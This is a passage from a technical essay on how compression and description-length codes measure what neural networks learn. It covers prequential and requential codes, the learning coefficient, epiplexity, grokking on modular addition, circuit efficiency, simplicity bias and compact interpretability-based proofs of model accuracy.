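A table can also serve as the model. It has 16 rows of one bit each, and the labels again take no further bits, so the message is 16 bits long, the same as the plain list. The labels have only moved from the data part of the message to the model part.

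Suppose the label of 4 was mistyped as "high". The sender can keep the cut and add a correction, using 4.09 bits for the number of errors and 4 bits for the position of the one error. Including the cut, the total is 12.2 bits, which is below 16. The total is the same whether we count the correction as part of the model or as part of the data.

A prequential code encodes each label using predictions learned from the labels before it. The receiver has already decoded those labels and can learn the same predictions from them, so the sender never sends a model. A label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose the prediction is a vote among all cut positions that fit the labels so far, and the numbers arrive in the order 8, 12, 4, 10, 11 and then the rest.

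| Number | Label | Cuts that fit the earlier labels | Cuts that also fit this label | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | low | 17 | 9 | 0.92 |
| 12 | high | 9 | 4 | 1.17 |
| 4 | low | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | low | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | low | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| the other eleven | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total is again 4.09 bits. It would be the same in any other order, because the probabilities always multiply to 1/17. A table can't predict the label of a number it has not stored, so it needs one bit for each of the 16 labels.

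In the running example, the rule takes 200 bits under the two-part code, and the training table takes about 22,600 under either code.

### Image networks

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured such codes for networks that classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. A plain list of the CIFAR-10 training labels takes 166,000 bits. A two-part code that sent an accurate network at 32 bits per weight took more than 428 million bits. The best compressed network they cite still took more than 14 million bits.

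Blier and Ollivier also tried the variational code. Its length is the KL divergence of a posterior from a prior, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds, plus the average code length of the labels under networks drawn from the posterior. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) treats it as a kind of two-part code, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the variational and two-part codes are equivalent when the posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis. Blier and Ollivier's paper gives two values for some of the variational results, so the table shows ranges.

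| Code | MNIST, bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain list of labels | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Best variational code | 22,200–24,100 | 95.5–98.2% | 89,000 | 61.6–66.5% |
| Best prequential code | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The rows describe different networks. Small networks gave the shortest variational codes, while deep ones gave the shortest prequential codes. Even so, the prequential code shows that the most accurate networks do compress their labels, contrary to what the variational results had suggested. Blier and Ollivier could not explain why the variational codes were so long, but they suspect causes such as a poor choice of posteriors or incomplete optimization.

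The prequential code uses a network retrained after 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, with each version encoding the next block of labels. Large networks predict badly when trained on only a few images, and the best one needed about 5,000 before its running total fell below that of the plain list of labels. Switching to whichever of several models did best on each block cut the total from 45,300 bits to 34,600.

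Each block is a held-out test for the network trained on the earlier blocks, so the prequential code length is a sum of held-out losses. Success on new data at every sample size therefore implies a short message. But this message encodes only the labels, for a receiver who already has every input and can rerun the training. A nearest-neighbour rule also gets a short prequential code when similar inputs share labels, although it stores every input it has seen.

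Random labels have no short code, by the same counting argument that applies to tables. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels to minimize the variational code length, the length settled at that of a plain list of the labels, and the weights contained no information about them.

### The learning coefficient

Under classical assumptions, the two-part and prequential codes have nearly the same length, and describing a model with d weights adds (d/2) log₂ n bits for n examples. For a million weights and 50,000 images, that is 7.8 million bits, far more than it takes to encode the labels. The assumptions fail for neural networks because many different settings of the weights give the same predictions.

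In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct a two-part code that uses this redundancy. To name a hypothesis, the sender uses −log₂ V bits, where V is the share of the weight space that gives nearly the same predictions. "Nearly" means an extra loss of about 1/n per example, which adds up to a constant over n examples. As n grows, V shrinks roughly like n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient, so describing the network takes λ log₂ n bits, apart from smaller terms.

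Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, and its loss is lowest when both are zero. With a million examples, the code length depends on how the loss rises as the weights move away from zero.

| Extra loss | Share of settings within 1/1,000,000 | Bits | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.00008% | 20.3 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 0.1% | 10.0 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | 3.2% | 5.0 | 1/4 |

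The classical value for two weights is d/2 = 1. A weight that has no effect adds nothing to the code length, and a weight whose small errors barely matter adds less than half of log₂ n bits.

The total message length, in nats, is about n × loss + λ ln n, so the best solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while another has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 50. The simpler setting gives the shorter message up to about 7,100 examples, and the more accurate one does after that.

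Urdshals and colleagues then compared λ with compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They estimated λ from how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly near their trained values. To measure compressibility, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and noted when the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a larger estimated λ needed more levels. Over a wide range of checkpoints, a straight line fitted to this relation accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

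That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and any two measures that grow with time would correlate across checkpoints. The absolute values also don't fit the theory. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, so the formula would allow 6.9 billion weights to be rounded to less than a millionth of a bit each. The paper acknowledges that its estimates may be far from the true λ and depend on the estimator's settings. Its results were also less regular for other compression methods. When the experimenters replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relation mostly held but flattened late in the largest model's training.

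The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly. It proves that a short code exists under those conditions, but it doesn't provide a certified code length for a particular language model.

### Recording only the teacher's choices

A prequential code for a language model has to encode the exact training text, including all its unpredictable details. These details keep adding bits at a steady rate even after the model has stopped learning. Many of them don't matter for the finished model, which would work about as well if it had been trained on a different sample of similar text.

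*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to build a much shorter code. A model called the student trains only on text that it generates itself. A teacher, usually a model with the same architecture trained on real text, selects which of the generated text to use.

1. The student generates numbered candidate batches of text, using pseudorandom numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
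2. The sender accepts one candidate by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender records the number of that candidate.
4. Sender and receiver both train their copies of the student on the accepted batch.

Suppose the student gives the words "cat" and "dog" a probability of 1/2 each, and the teacher gives them 3/4 and 1/4. If the sender draws candidates from the student and accepts every "cat" but only one "dog" in three, the accepted words follow the teacher's distribution, with three cats for every dog. The KL divergence of the teacher from the student is 0.19 bits, while encoding a particular word using the student's predictions would take one bit. If the two models agree, the sender can always accept the first candidate.

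The average length of the whole code is at most the sum, over all training steps, of

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits,

where KL is the divergence of the teacher from the student on that step's batch. The batches contain more than 100,000 tokens, so the last two terms are negligible. The receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real text.

Finding an acceptable candidate takes about 2^KL attempts. At 0.05 bits per token, a batch of half a million tokens has a KL of about 26,000 bits, so nobody could run this search. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution of training text, and add up the divergences. This takes 2.33 times as much computing as ordinary training. The calculated length is enough for an error bound, which only requires that the short code exists. They also show that, for a model of 100 million weights,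 the actual code length would very probably be within 1% of the calculated one.

The teacher must stay close to the student to keep the messages short, but far enough ahead to improve it. One technique averages the teacher's weights over recent steps to remove noise. Another periodically resets the teacher to the student's weights, then pauses the student and trains the teacher on real text until it regains its former loss. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was.

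### How short the codes are

Qiu and colleagues trained models of 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens each, using two collections of web text and one of small images. The requential code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. The prequential code was longer than the 3.2 billion bits needed to store the weights at 32 bits each, while the requential code stayed below the 400 million bits needed at four bits each, though by a smaller margin on one text collection.

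The code length at a fixed loss fell as the number of weights grew, in models with 1.7 million to 247 million weights and, on one text collection, up to a billion. For the largest models it was well below one bit per weight, the least that rounding each weight can achieve. An ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, also needed fewer bits than a single network at the same loss. Eight networks of 77 million weights needed fewer bits together than one alone, because a single stream of messages rebuilds all of them.

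So the number of weights is a poor measure of how much a network has stored. But part of the effect may come from the method, because larger models also bring more computing power to the decoding. Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might compress further if a larger model encoded their training data.

These codes are short compared with the training data but much longer than the nine-character rule. Even at one bit per weight, a model with 100 million weights takes 100 million bits to describe, enough to list more than three million exceptions at 30 bits each.

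### Error bounds and repeated data

Earlier per-token bounds for language models used weights rounded to four bits. Using the requential code in the same formula gives tighter bounds, even when the four-bit method is idealized by assuming that rounding loses no accuracy. On one collection of web text, with 2 billion training tokens, the bound fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as model size increased from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 possible characters would give 6.58 bits per character.

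When the training data grow with the model at 20 tokens per weight, the code length per weight falls as a power of the model's size. If this trend continues, the guaranteed gap between training loss and expected loss will shrink toward zero. The trend was fitted to the five largest models, so extrapolating it is reasonable, but it may not hold. The largest model on the web-text collection still had a gap of 0.38 bits per character.

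As with other compression bounds, the guarantee covers only the compressed model, here the student. To get a code for a network trained in the ordinary way, one must first distill it into a student. This is a serious limit for anyone who wants to know whether a particular existing model is compact.

The code also counts information that the student learned but has since forgotten. Each training step adds bits and no later step removes any, so the message can include bits that the final weights no longer reflect.

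In one experiment, the models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the penalty for code length rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound was best after about one pass. Qiu and colleagues read this as a prediction of overfitting, in which training loss and test loss drift apart as the model memorizes. This is plausible, but the bound can get worse without the test loss getting worse. The code can only grow, and the number of distinct tokens stays fixed, so the penalty would rise with repetition even if the model memorized very little.

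### Learned structure and random content

A long training text contains both regularities that a model can learn and details that it can't predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate them using a two-part code with a time limit. Among all programs that run within the limit, they pick the one that minimizes

program length + average code length of the data under the program.

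The length of that program is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data, and the average code length is the time-bounded entropy. If the sixteen labels came from coin tosses, the best program would give each label a probability of 1/2. Epiplexity would be close to zero, and the entropy would be 16 bits. A table of one sample's tosses wouldn't help, because the average covers every sample that the coin could produce. Data that repeat a simple pattern have low epiplexity and low entropy.

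The time limit matters for data that only look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. With unlimited time, one could describe the string by its seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that under the time limit, the string's entropy is almost its full length and its epiplexity is almost constant.

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice people use neural networks. A common shortcut estimates the bits in a model as the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Random text leaves the curve flat and repetitive text makes it drop at once, so both give small areas. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate a heuristic because it subtracts one upper limit from another and doesn't correspond to an actual message. The requential code, which does correspond to an actual message, was usually several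 times shorter than the heuristic estimate but mostly ranked data sets the same way.

Qiu and colleagues ranked data sets of 5 billion tokens each by a code length that excludes unpredictable details, using one training pass to prevent memorization. Random strings and repetitive strings produced very short codes, images much longer ones, and text the longest. The prequential code, which includes unpredictable details, gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text.

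A simple rule can produce data in which a network learns no structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and an eight-row table determines each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15 the models soon predicted almost perfectly, and with rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they learned more structure. With rule 30 they made no progress, so the estimated entropy was as high as possible and the estimated epiplexity was almost zero.

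Finzi and colleagues conclude that rule 30's output is intractable to predict with limited computation. But a short program could simulate the 48 steps with only 3,072 cell updates. Under Finzi and colleagues' definition, both quantities would be small if the time limit allowed this simulation. The measurement therefore describes what these networks learned by training, and their failure on new data did not mean that no compact rule existed.

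Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position either before or after the moves. With enough computing, the models given the position first had a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity, probably because working back from a position to the moves requires a better representation of the board. A model can therefore learn more even if it does worse on held-out data.

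Epiplexity doesn't distinguish a rule from a useful table. Suppose each of the 12,769 pairs has a fixed answer, chosen at random from 113 possibilities. A table row holding one pair's answer takes 6.82 bits to store and saves 6.82 bits each time the pair occurs. With fewer than 12,769 draws, a row saves fewer bits on average than it takes to store, so the best program stores nothing. With ten draws per pair, the labels would take about 871,000 bits as a plain list, and the complete table replaces them with 87,087. The epiplexity is about 87,000 bits, all of it a lookup table.

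## Small experiments where networks move from storing to computing

Code length doesn't distinguish a rule from a useful table, but researchers can analyze the weights of very small networks to find out how they produce their answers. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition.

### A delayed jump in accuracy

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described small transformers that learned to answer all their training examples but did badly on held-out examples. Much later in training, accuracy on the held-out examples rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

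Nanda and colleagues studied it in the running example, training on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. Their one-layer transformer has about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take 7.3 million bits, about 280 times as many as a plain list of the training labels, so the network has ample room for a table. Each training step used all the training pairs and pulled every weight slightly toward zero (weight decay). Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low until around step 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Five runs with different random starting weights all behaved this way.

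The effect is very reliable on tasks of this kind. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) covers multiplication modulo three primes and composition in six groups, such as applying rearrangements of five objects one after another. Of the 180 runs, 179 grokked.

### Adding by rotation

The trained network adds by rotation. A frequency k turns the number a into the angle 2πka/113, and adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A sum of 113 or more goes past a full turn, which does the subtraction automatically. With w = 2πk/113, the network's algorithm has four steps:

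1. The embedding, a matrix with one row of values for each input number, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network combines these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The output layer adds up these cosines over several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

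The cosine in step 3 is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others, but with one frequency the margin can be tiny. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

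Sums of these cosines account for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, which gives much stronger evidence than its resemblance to a formula. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the cosines and sines of these five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

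The network still stores something like a small table. The algorithm needs ten values for each of the 113 input numbers and ten for each of the 113 possible answers. Every pair that contains 17 uses the same row for 17, whereas a complete table of sums has a separate row for each pair. The small table is a clear example of model-like structure, although it takes far more bits than the nine-character rule.

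### The rule before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues had the algorithm, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output, which shows how well the algorithm works alone. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with only those five frequencies removed. A solution that stores the training pairs should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect it.

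| Training steps | Held-out loss | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without the five frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | high | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first phase the network memorizes the training answers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this kind of solution as a distributed lookup table. In the second phase the network gradually switches to computing those answers with the Fourier algorithm. Accuracy on new data jumps in the third phase, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorized solution.

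The network therefore contained much of the rule for thousands of steps while still failing on new pairs. A network can have a compact rule despite poor held-out accuracy, because stored answers can outweigh the rule in its output. Researchers can use these measures only after training, because they need the final network to know which frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

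### Compressing the network as it trains

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tracked the description length of such networks during training. Raw weights compress badly, because they contain a lot of random noise from their starting values and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplify the weights as far as the loss allows before they compress them:

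1. They approximate each weight matrix by a product of smaller ones that keeps only its strongest directions, if this takes fewer numbers.
2. They round the remaining numbers to multiples of a common step size.
3. They reject the simplified network if its training loss differs from the original by 1 or more.
4. They compress an accepted network with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the file size.

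The method searches over the number of directions and the step size for the smallest file. The size of that file is an upper limit on the length of the network's shortest description, and it is 30 to 40 times tighter than the limit from naive compression. A tolerance of 1 is fairly loose when uniform guessing has a loss of only 4.73, but the main pattern also appeared at other tolerances.

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication modulo 113, and on 30% for subtraction and division. They averaged the main curves over six random seeds and an opening comparison on multiplication over three. In regularized networks, the code length rose while the network memorized its training pairs, then fell as held-out accuracy rose. In networks without regularization, the code length stayed high and the network never generalized during the experiment.

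The rise and fall in file size is visible only with a good compressor. Without the simplification, the file size hardly changed during training. With rounding alone, the codes were about twice as long, and the rise and fall disappeared on two of the four tasks for networks trained with only weight decay.

DeMoss and colleagues then put the file size into the compression bound that Lotfi and colleagues had used for language models, which is the Occam bound with a small extra term. The bound was vacuous for every network. For addition, with 2,554 training pairs, a network's description would have to be shorter than about 7,200 bits to guarantee better accuracy than blind guessing. A one-layer network takes about 7.3 million bits uncompressed and would still take about 180,000 after 40-fold compression. A plain list of the training labels takes 17,400 bits. The compressed networks are therefore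 probably too large to rule out a lookup table by size alone, and the evidence comes from how their sizes change.

DeMoss and colleagues blame the large number of weights and the small data set. But even a network stripped down to the Fourier algorithm might not pass, because it would need about 2,260 stored values, or about 9,000 bits at four bits each. A shorter description would have to use the fact that the values lie on sine waves, which a general file compressor is unlikely to detect.

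DeMoss (2025), in *Complexity Dynamics of Learning Systems*, suggests searching a trained network for the few directions that matter, for example using the curvature of the loss. This method works on existing networks, whereas the tightest compression bounds require training in a restricted space from the start.

### Does simplification cause the jump?

In these experiments the code got shorter when accuracy rose, but regularization could have caused both changes. DeMoss and colleagues designed a regularizer that adds noise to the weights and penalizes matrices that use many directions. Their compressor produces shorter files when weights tolerate noise and matrices use few directions, so the design partly accounts for the short files. The 2024 paper suggests that a transition in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking, while DeMoss's thesis, which reports largely the same experiments,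 claims to have demonstrated it. The paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, found a similar fall with a measure that doesn't involve the size of the weights. They check whether the output changes linearly as they move in a straight line from one input to another. Inputs connected this way can share a linear formula, and the linear mapping number estimates how many such formulas the network uses. On addition modulo 31, composition of rearrangements of four objects, and bitwise XOR, the number fell steadily between memorization and generalization. It also had a simpler relationship to held-out loss than the size of the weights did.

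The fall was clear only in the first hidden layer, though. On the XOR task, the number also rose again after the network had generalized, then fell a second time. Liu and colleagues think the network moved between two correct solutions. For each of the five digits, it could handle all four combinations of bits separately, or treat (0,1) and (1,0) alike and handle three. That gives 20 or 15 cases in total, which matches the turning points near those values. They leave a direct check to later work, but if they are right, held-out accuracy didn't show which solution the network was using.

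*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests whether low-rank weights cause grokking. Effective rank, a measure of how many directions a weight matrix actually uses, fell by about 60% in transformers that grokked, compared with 15–23% in those that didn't. In a simpler feed-forward network that grokked, it fell by only 10%. If low rank causes grokking, capping the rank from the start of training should speed it up. But the caps delayed grokking in the feed-forward network. In the transformer, capping one matrix either delayed grokking or didn't change its timing, and capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. The comparison networks also had factorized matrices, but at full rank, so factorization alone can't explain the difference.

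This is good evidence against low rank as the cause, though a network can become simpler without losing rank. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also finds that several indicators of complexity drop together at the jump. It presents compression in transformers as a hypothesis about the mechanism and says it has not proved anything about gradient descent.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

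*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism for grokking based on weight size rather than description length. A circuit is a part of the network that turns inputs into output scores, and it is more efficient if it produces the same scores from smaller weights. Training raises the scores of correct answers while weight decay shrinks the weights, so the more efficient circuit gradually strengthens at the expense of the less efficient one. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn.

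A memorizing circuit has to accommodate every new training example, so it should need larger weights as the data grow, while a general circuit should not. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions on addition modulo 113. Networks that memorized random labels needed larger weights to produce the same scores when there were more labels, while the size of the weights in networks that used the trigonometric algorithm didn't depend on the amount of data. The two kinds of network need equally large weights at a critical amount of data, somewhat below 1,500 pairs.

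This led to two predictions. The first was that a network that has already grokked should return to memorizing if it continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size. Held-out accuracy did fall from near 100% to near zero, and the drop came at the same data size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking, and it also appeared on other tasks. The second prediction was that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly settled at partial accuracy, such as 83%. Predictions made in advance are better evidence than curves that happen to move together.

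But weight decay and description length don't always favour the same solution. A 200-bit rule is shorter than a list of about 30 or more labels, yet weight decay still favours memorization between 30 pairs and the critical size. This is probably because the network's version of the rule, with its rows of sines and cosines, is much larger than the Python expression.

Varma and colleagues built a small simulation to show that their conditions are enough for grokking. Its two circuits are both lookup tables with adjustable strengths. One is correct on all inputs, and the other only on the training inputs. When the complete table is more efficient but gains strength more slowly, accuracy on new data jumps late, as it does in a real network. The shape of an accuracy curve therefore can't establish that a network has replaced a table with a rule.

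The main gap in the account is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and speculate that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker effect. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows that other penalties, such as one on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, can also produce grokking. It cites further work that speeds up grokking with no regularization. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that some jumps in accuracy coincide with rapid increases in the size of the weights, but describes the causal link as unclear.

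Unregularized networks that seem never to grok may also just need more training. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay to the gap in weight size between the memorizing and the structured solution, which regularization closes gradually. With very weak regularization, the gap doesn't close within a practical training time.

### A preference that exists before training

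In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied a bias toward simple functions that is present even in untrained networks. Their networks take seven-bit inputs and give yes-or-no answers, so each function can be written as a list of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how well a Lempel–Ziv method, a standard kind of text compression, shortens its list of answers. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

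Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakened the preference for simple functions in a ten-layer network with tanh units. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a function fell roughly like 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the probability fell more slowly, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one.

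There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so a probability of 2^(−K) for each one offsets their number, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability fell only like 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely as those of complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. Across 1,000 random starts per target, the network with the weaker preference made many more errors on simple targets. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked among all the fitting functions with equal probability did no better than chance.

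A wider starting distribution also affects how training proceeds, so it might change more than the preference for simplicity. To address this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the untrained network's probability for each level of complexity by the chance that good functions of that complexity fit the training data. The product closely matched the functions that trained networks reached. This makes the experiment stronger evidence than the grokking curves that simplicity itself matters. Widening the starting distribution also raised the error on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, where they could not feasibly do the calculation directly.

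These networks generalized as soon as they fit the training data, without a later compression phase. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity by compressing the list of 128 answers, not the weights. A network can compute a simple function in a needlessly complicated way, so simple answers don't guarantee a compact mechanism inside.

### Tasks without a short exact rule

Modular arithmetic is a favourable case because it has a short, exact rule that researchers know in advance. Even closely related tasks are harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some modular operations have no known Fourier-type formula. The useful indicator of progress is the small number of dominant frequencies for addition, but a bias toward either sines or cosines for multiplication.

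Grokking also occurs on problems with no such formula. Ziming Liu and colleagues produced it on ordinary machine-learning data by starting from very large weights, and *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* cites work in which deep networks grok MNIST in stages. In that work, the size of the weights was a poor predictor of generalization. DeMoss and colleagues measured code lengths for only four modular operations, so their results don't show whether the description also shrinks when a network groks images.

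Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to look different. Their account relies on two kinds of solution with nothing in between. Language involves spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and each part may have its own circuits that develop at their own speed. A language model could then replace some stored answers with rules and keep others, without a sudden jump in overall accuracy.

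## Proofs built from the inside of a network

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of how a network does modular addition by removing parts of the network and measuring the loss. A stricter test is to use such an account in a proof, since someone who understands how a network computes its answers should be able to prove that most of them are right without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method.

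Their proofs have two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network of a given type, never returns a number above that network's accuracy. The other is a record of running the program on one particular network. The argument is short, so they measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The guarantee doesn't depend on a training sample or carry a 5% chance of failure, though it ignores the computer's rounding errors. It also requires knowing the right answer to every input.

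### Running every input

The simplest proof of a network's accuracy, brute force, runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but uses no information about how the network works. In effect, it treats the network as a lookup table and checks every row. No shorter proof can establish the exact accuracy of an arbitrary table, because any unread row could be wrong. A proof that reads half the rows can guarantee at most 50% accuracy.

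Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, with different random seeds, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible, and the networks' average accuracy on all possible sequences was 99.92%. The brute-force proof takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion.

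### Skipping inputs

An attention layer takes a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the sequence. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and it mainly raises its own score as the answer. The largest number therefore dominates the average and the network copies it to the output, with the order of the numbers hardly mattering.

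This lets a proof skip most sequences. For the sequence 5, 20, 63, 12, the proof keeps the largest number, 63, and the last number, 12, because the network computes its attention scores from the last number. It then considers simpler sequences in which at most one other number fills the remaining places, such as 5, 5, 63, 12 and 20, 20, 63, 12. Because the output is an average, a mixture of 5 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of the two. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it is therefore right on the original. This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three numbers to check. Gross and colleagues call this method the cubic proof, and it guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

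Shorter proofs have to group the third numbers as well. If the third number is far enough below the largest, it gets so little attention that the proof can assume the most harmful contribution any such number could make. If the gap is too small, the proof counts the sequence as wrong. In the network studied most closely, this rule alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as wrong.

Taking worst cases separately also loses accuracy. Suppose one part of the network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 63. The total is always zero, but adding the two separate worst cases gives −63, which no input produces. The fix is to move the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the average guarantee of the basic sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

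The table shows five of the 102 proof strategies, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| The same, with fewer matrix multiplications | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

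Shorter proofs generally give looser bounds. The fourth proof is longer than the third here, but its advantage would appear in larger networks.

The cubic proof takes 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, but its 34 million operations would be enough to check a table of 16.8 million rows at one operation each. The sub-cubic proof is a better demonstration. It guarantees 70% accuracy for the network with 2 million operations, enough to guarantee at most 12.5% for an arbitrary table. The network's 8,300 weights are also too few to store 16.8 million separate answers.

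### Unexplained dimensions

The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' term for how many numbers a proof still has to take from the network without an explanation. The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box with 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2^30 numbers in total. The cubic proof divides the network into five smaller tables and leaves only their entries unexplained, about 12,800 numbers.

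Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. The paper calls this correlation suggestive and reports no coefficient. The correlation is probably partly built in, because a proof needs operations to handle whatever is left unexplained. Still, the researchers didn't understand the parts they couldn't shorten. For example, they couldn't explain how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions, and all their proofs had to compute the full copying table.

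Some proofs assume that the attention scores depend on a single direction, the size of the number. Among proofs using the same strategy, the bound tended to be tighter for networks where this assumption was more accurate. For the strategy with the clearest trend, a straight line accounted for 41% of the variation. But across all strategies, proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds, because they also simplified the network more. A loose bound can come from a wrong account of the network or from an attempt at a very short proof.

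### Structureless noise

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Nearly everything in the product follows one direction. In the most closely studied network, that direction has a strength of about 7,440, and the next strongest has about 15. After the proof accounts for the main directions in each matrix, the remainder looks like random noise. Multiplying it out shows that it changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85, but the shorter proofs have to bound this change without multiplying the matrices.

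Each entry of a product is a sum of 32 terms. If their signs are effectively random, the sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 times as large as one term, but if all the signs agree, it is 32 times as large. A proof must allow for the larger sum unless it can rule out that the signs all agree. This could inflate the limit by a factor of up to 5.7 per multiplication, or about 180 (5.7³) over three in a row.

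| How the proof limits the remainder | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply some and assume the worst for the rest | 5.7 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 |
| Use only the sum of squared entries of each matrix | 2,732 |

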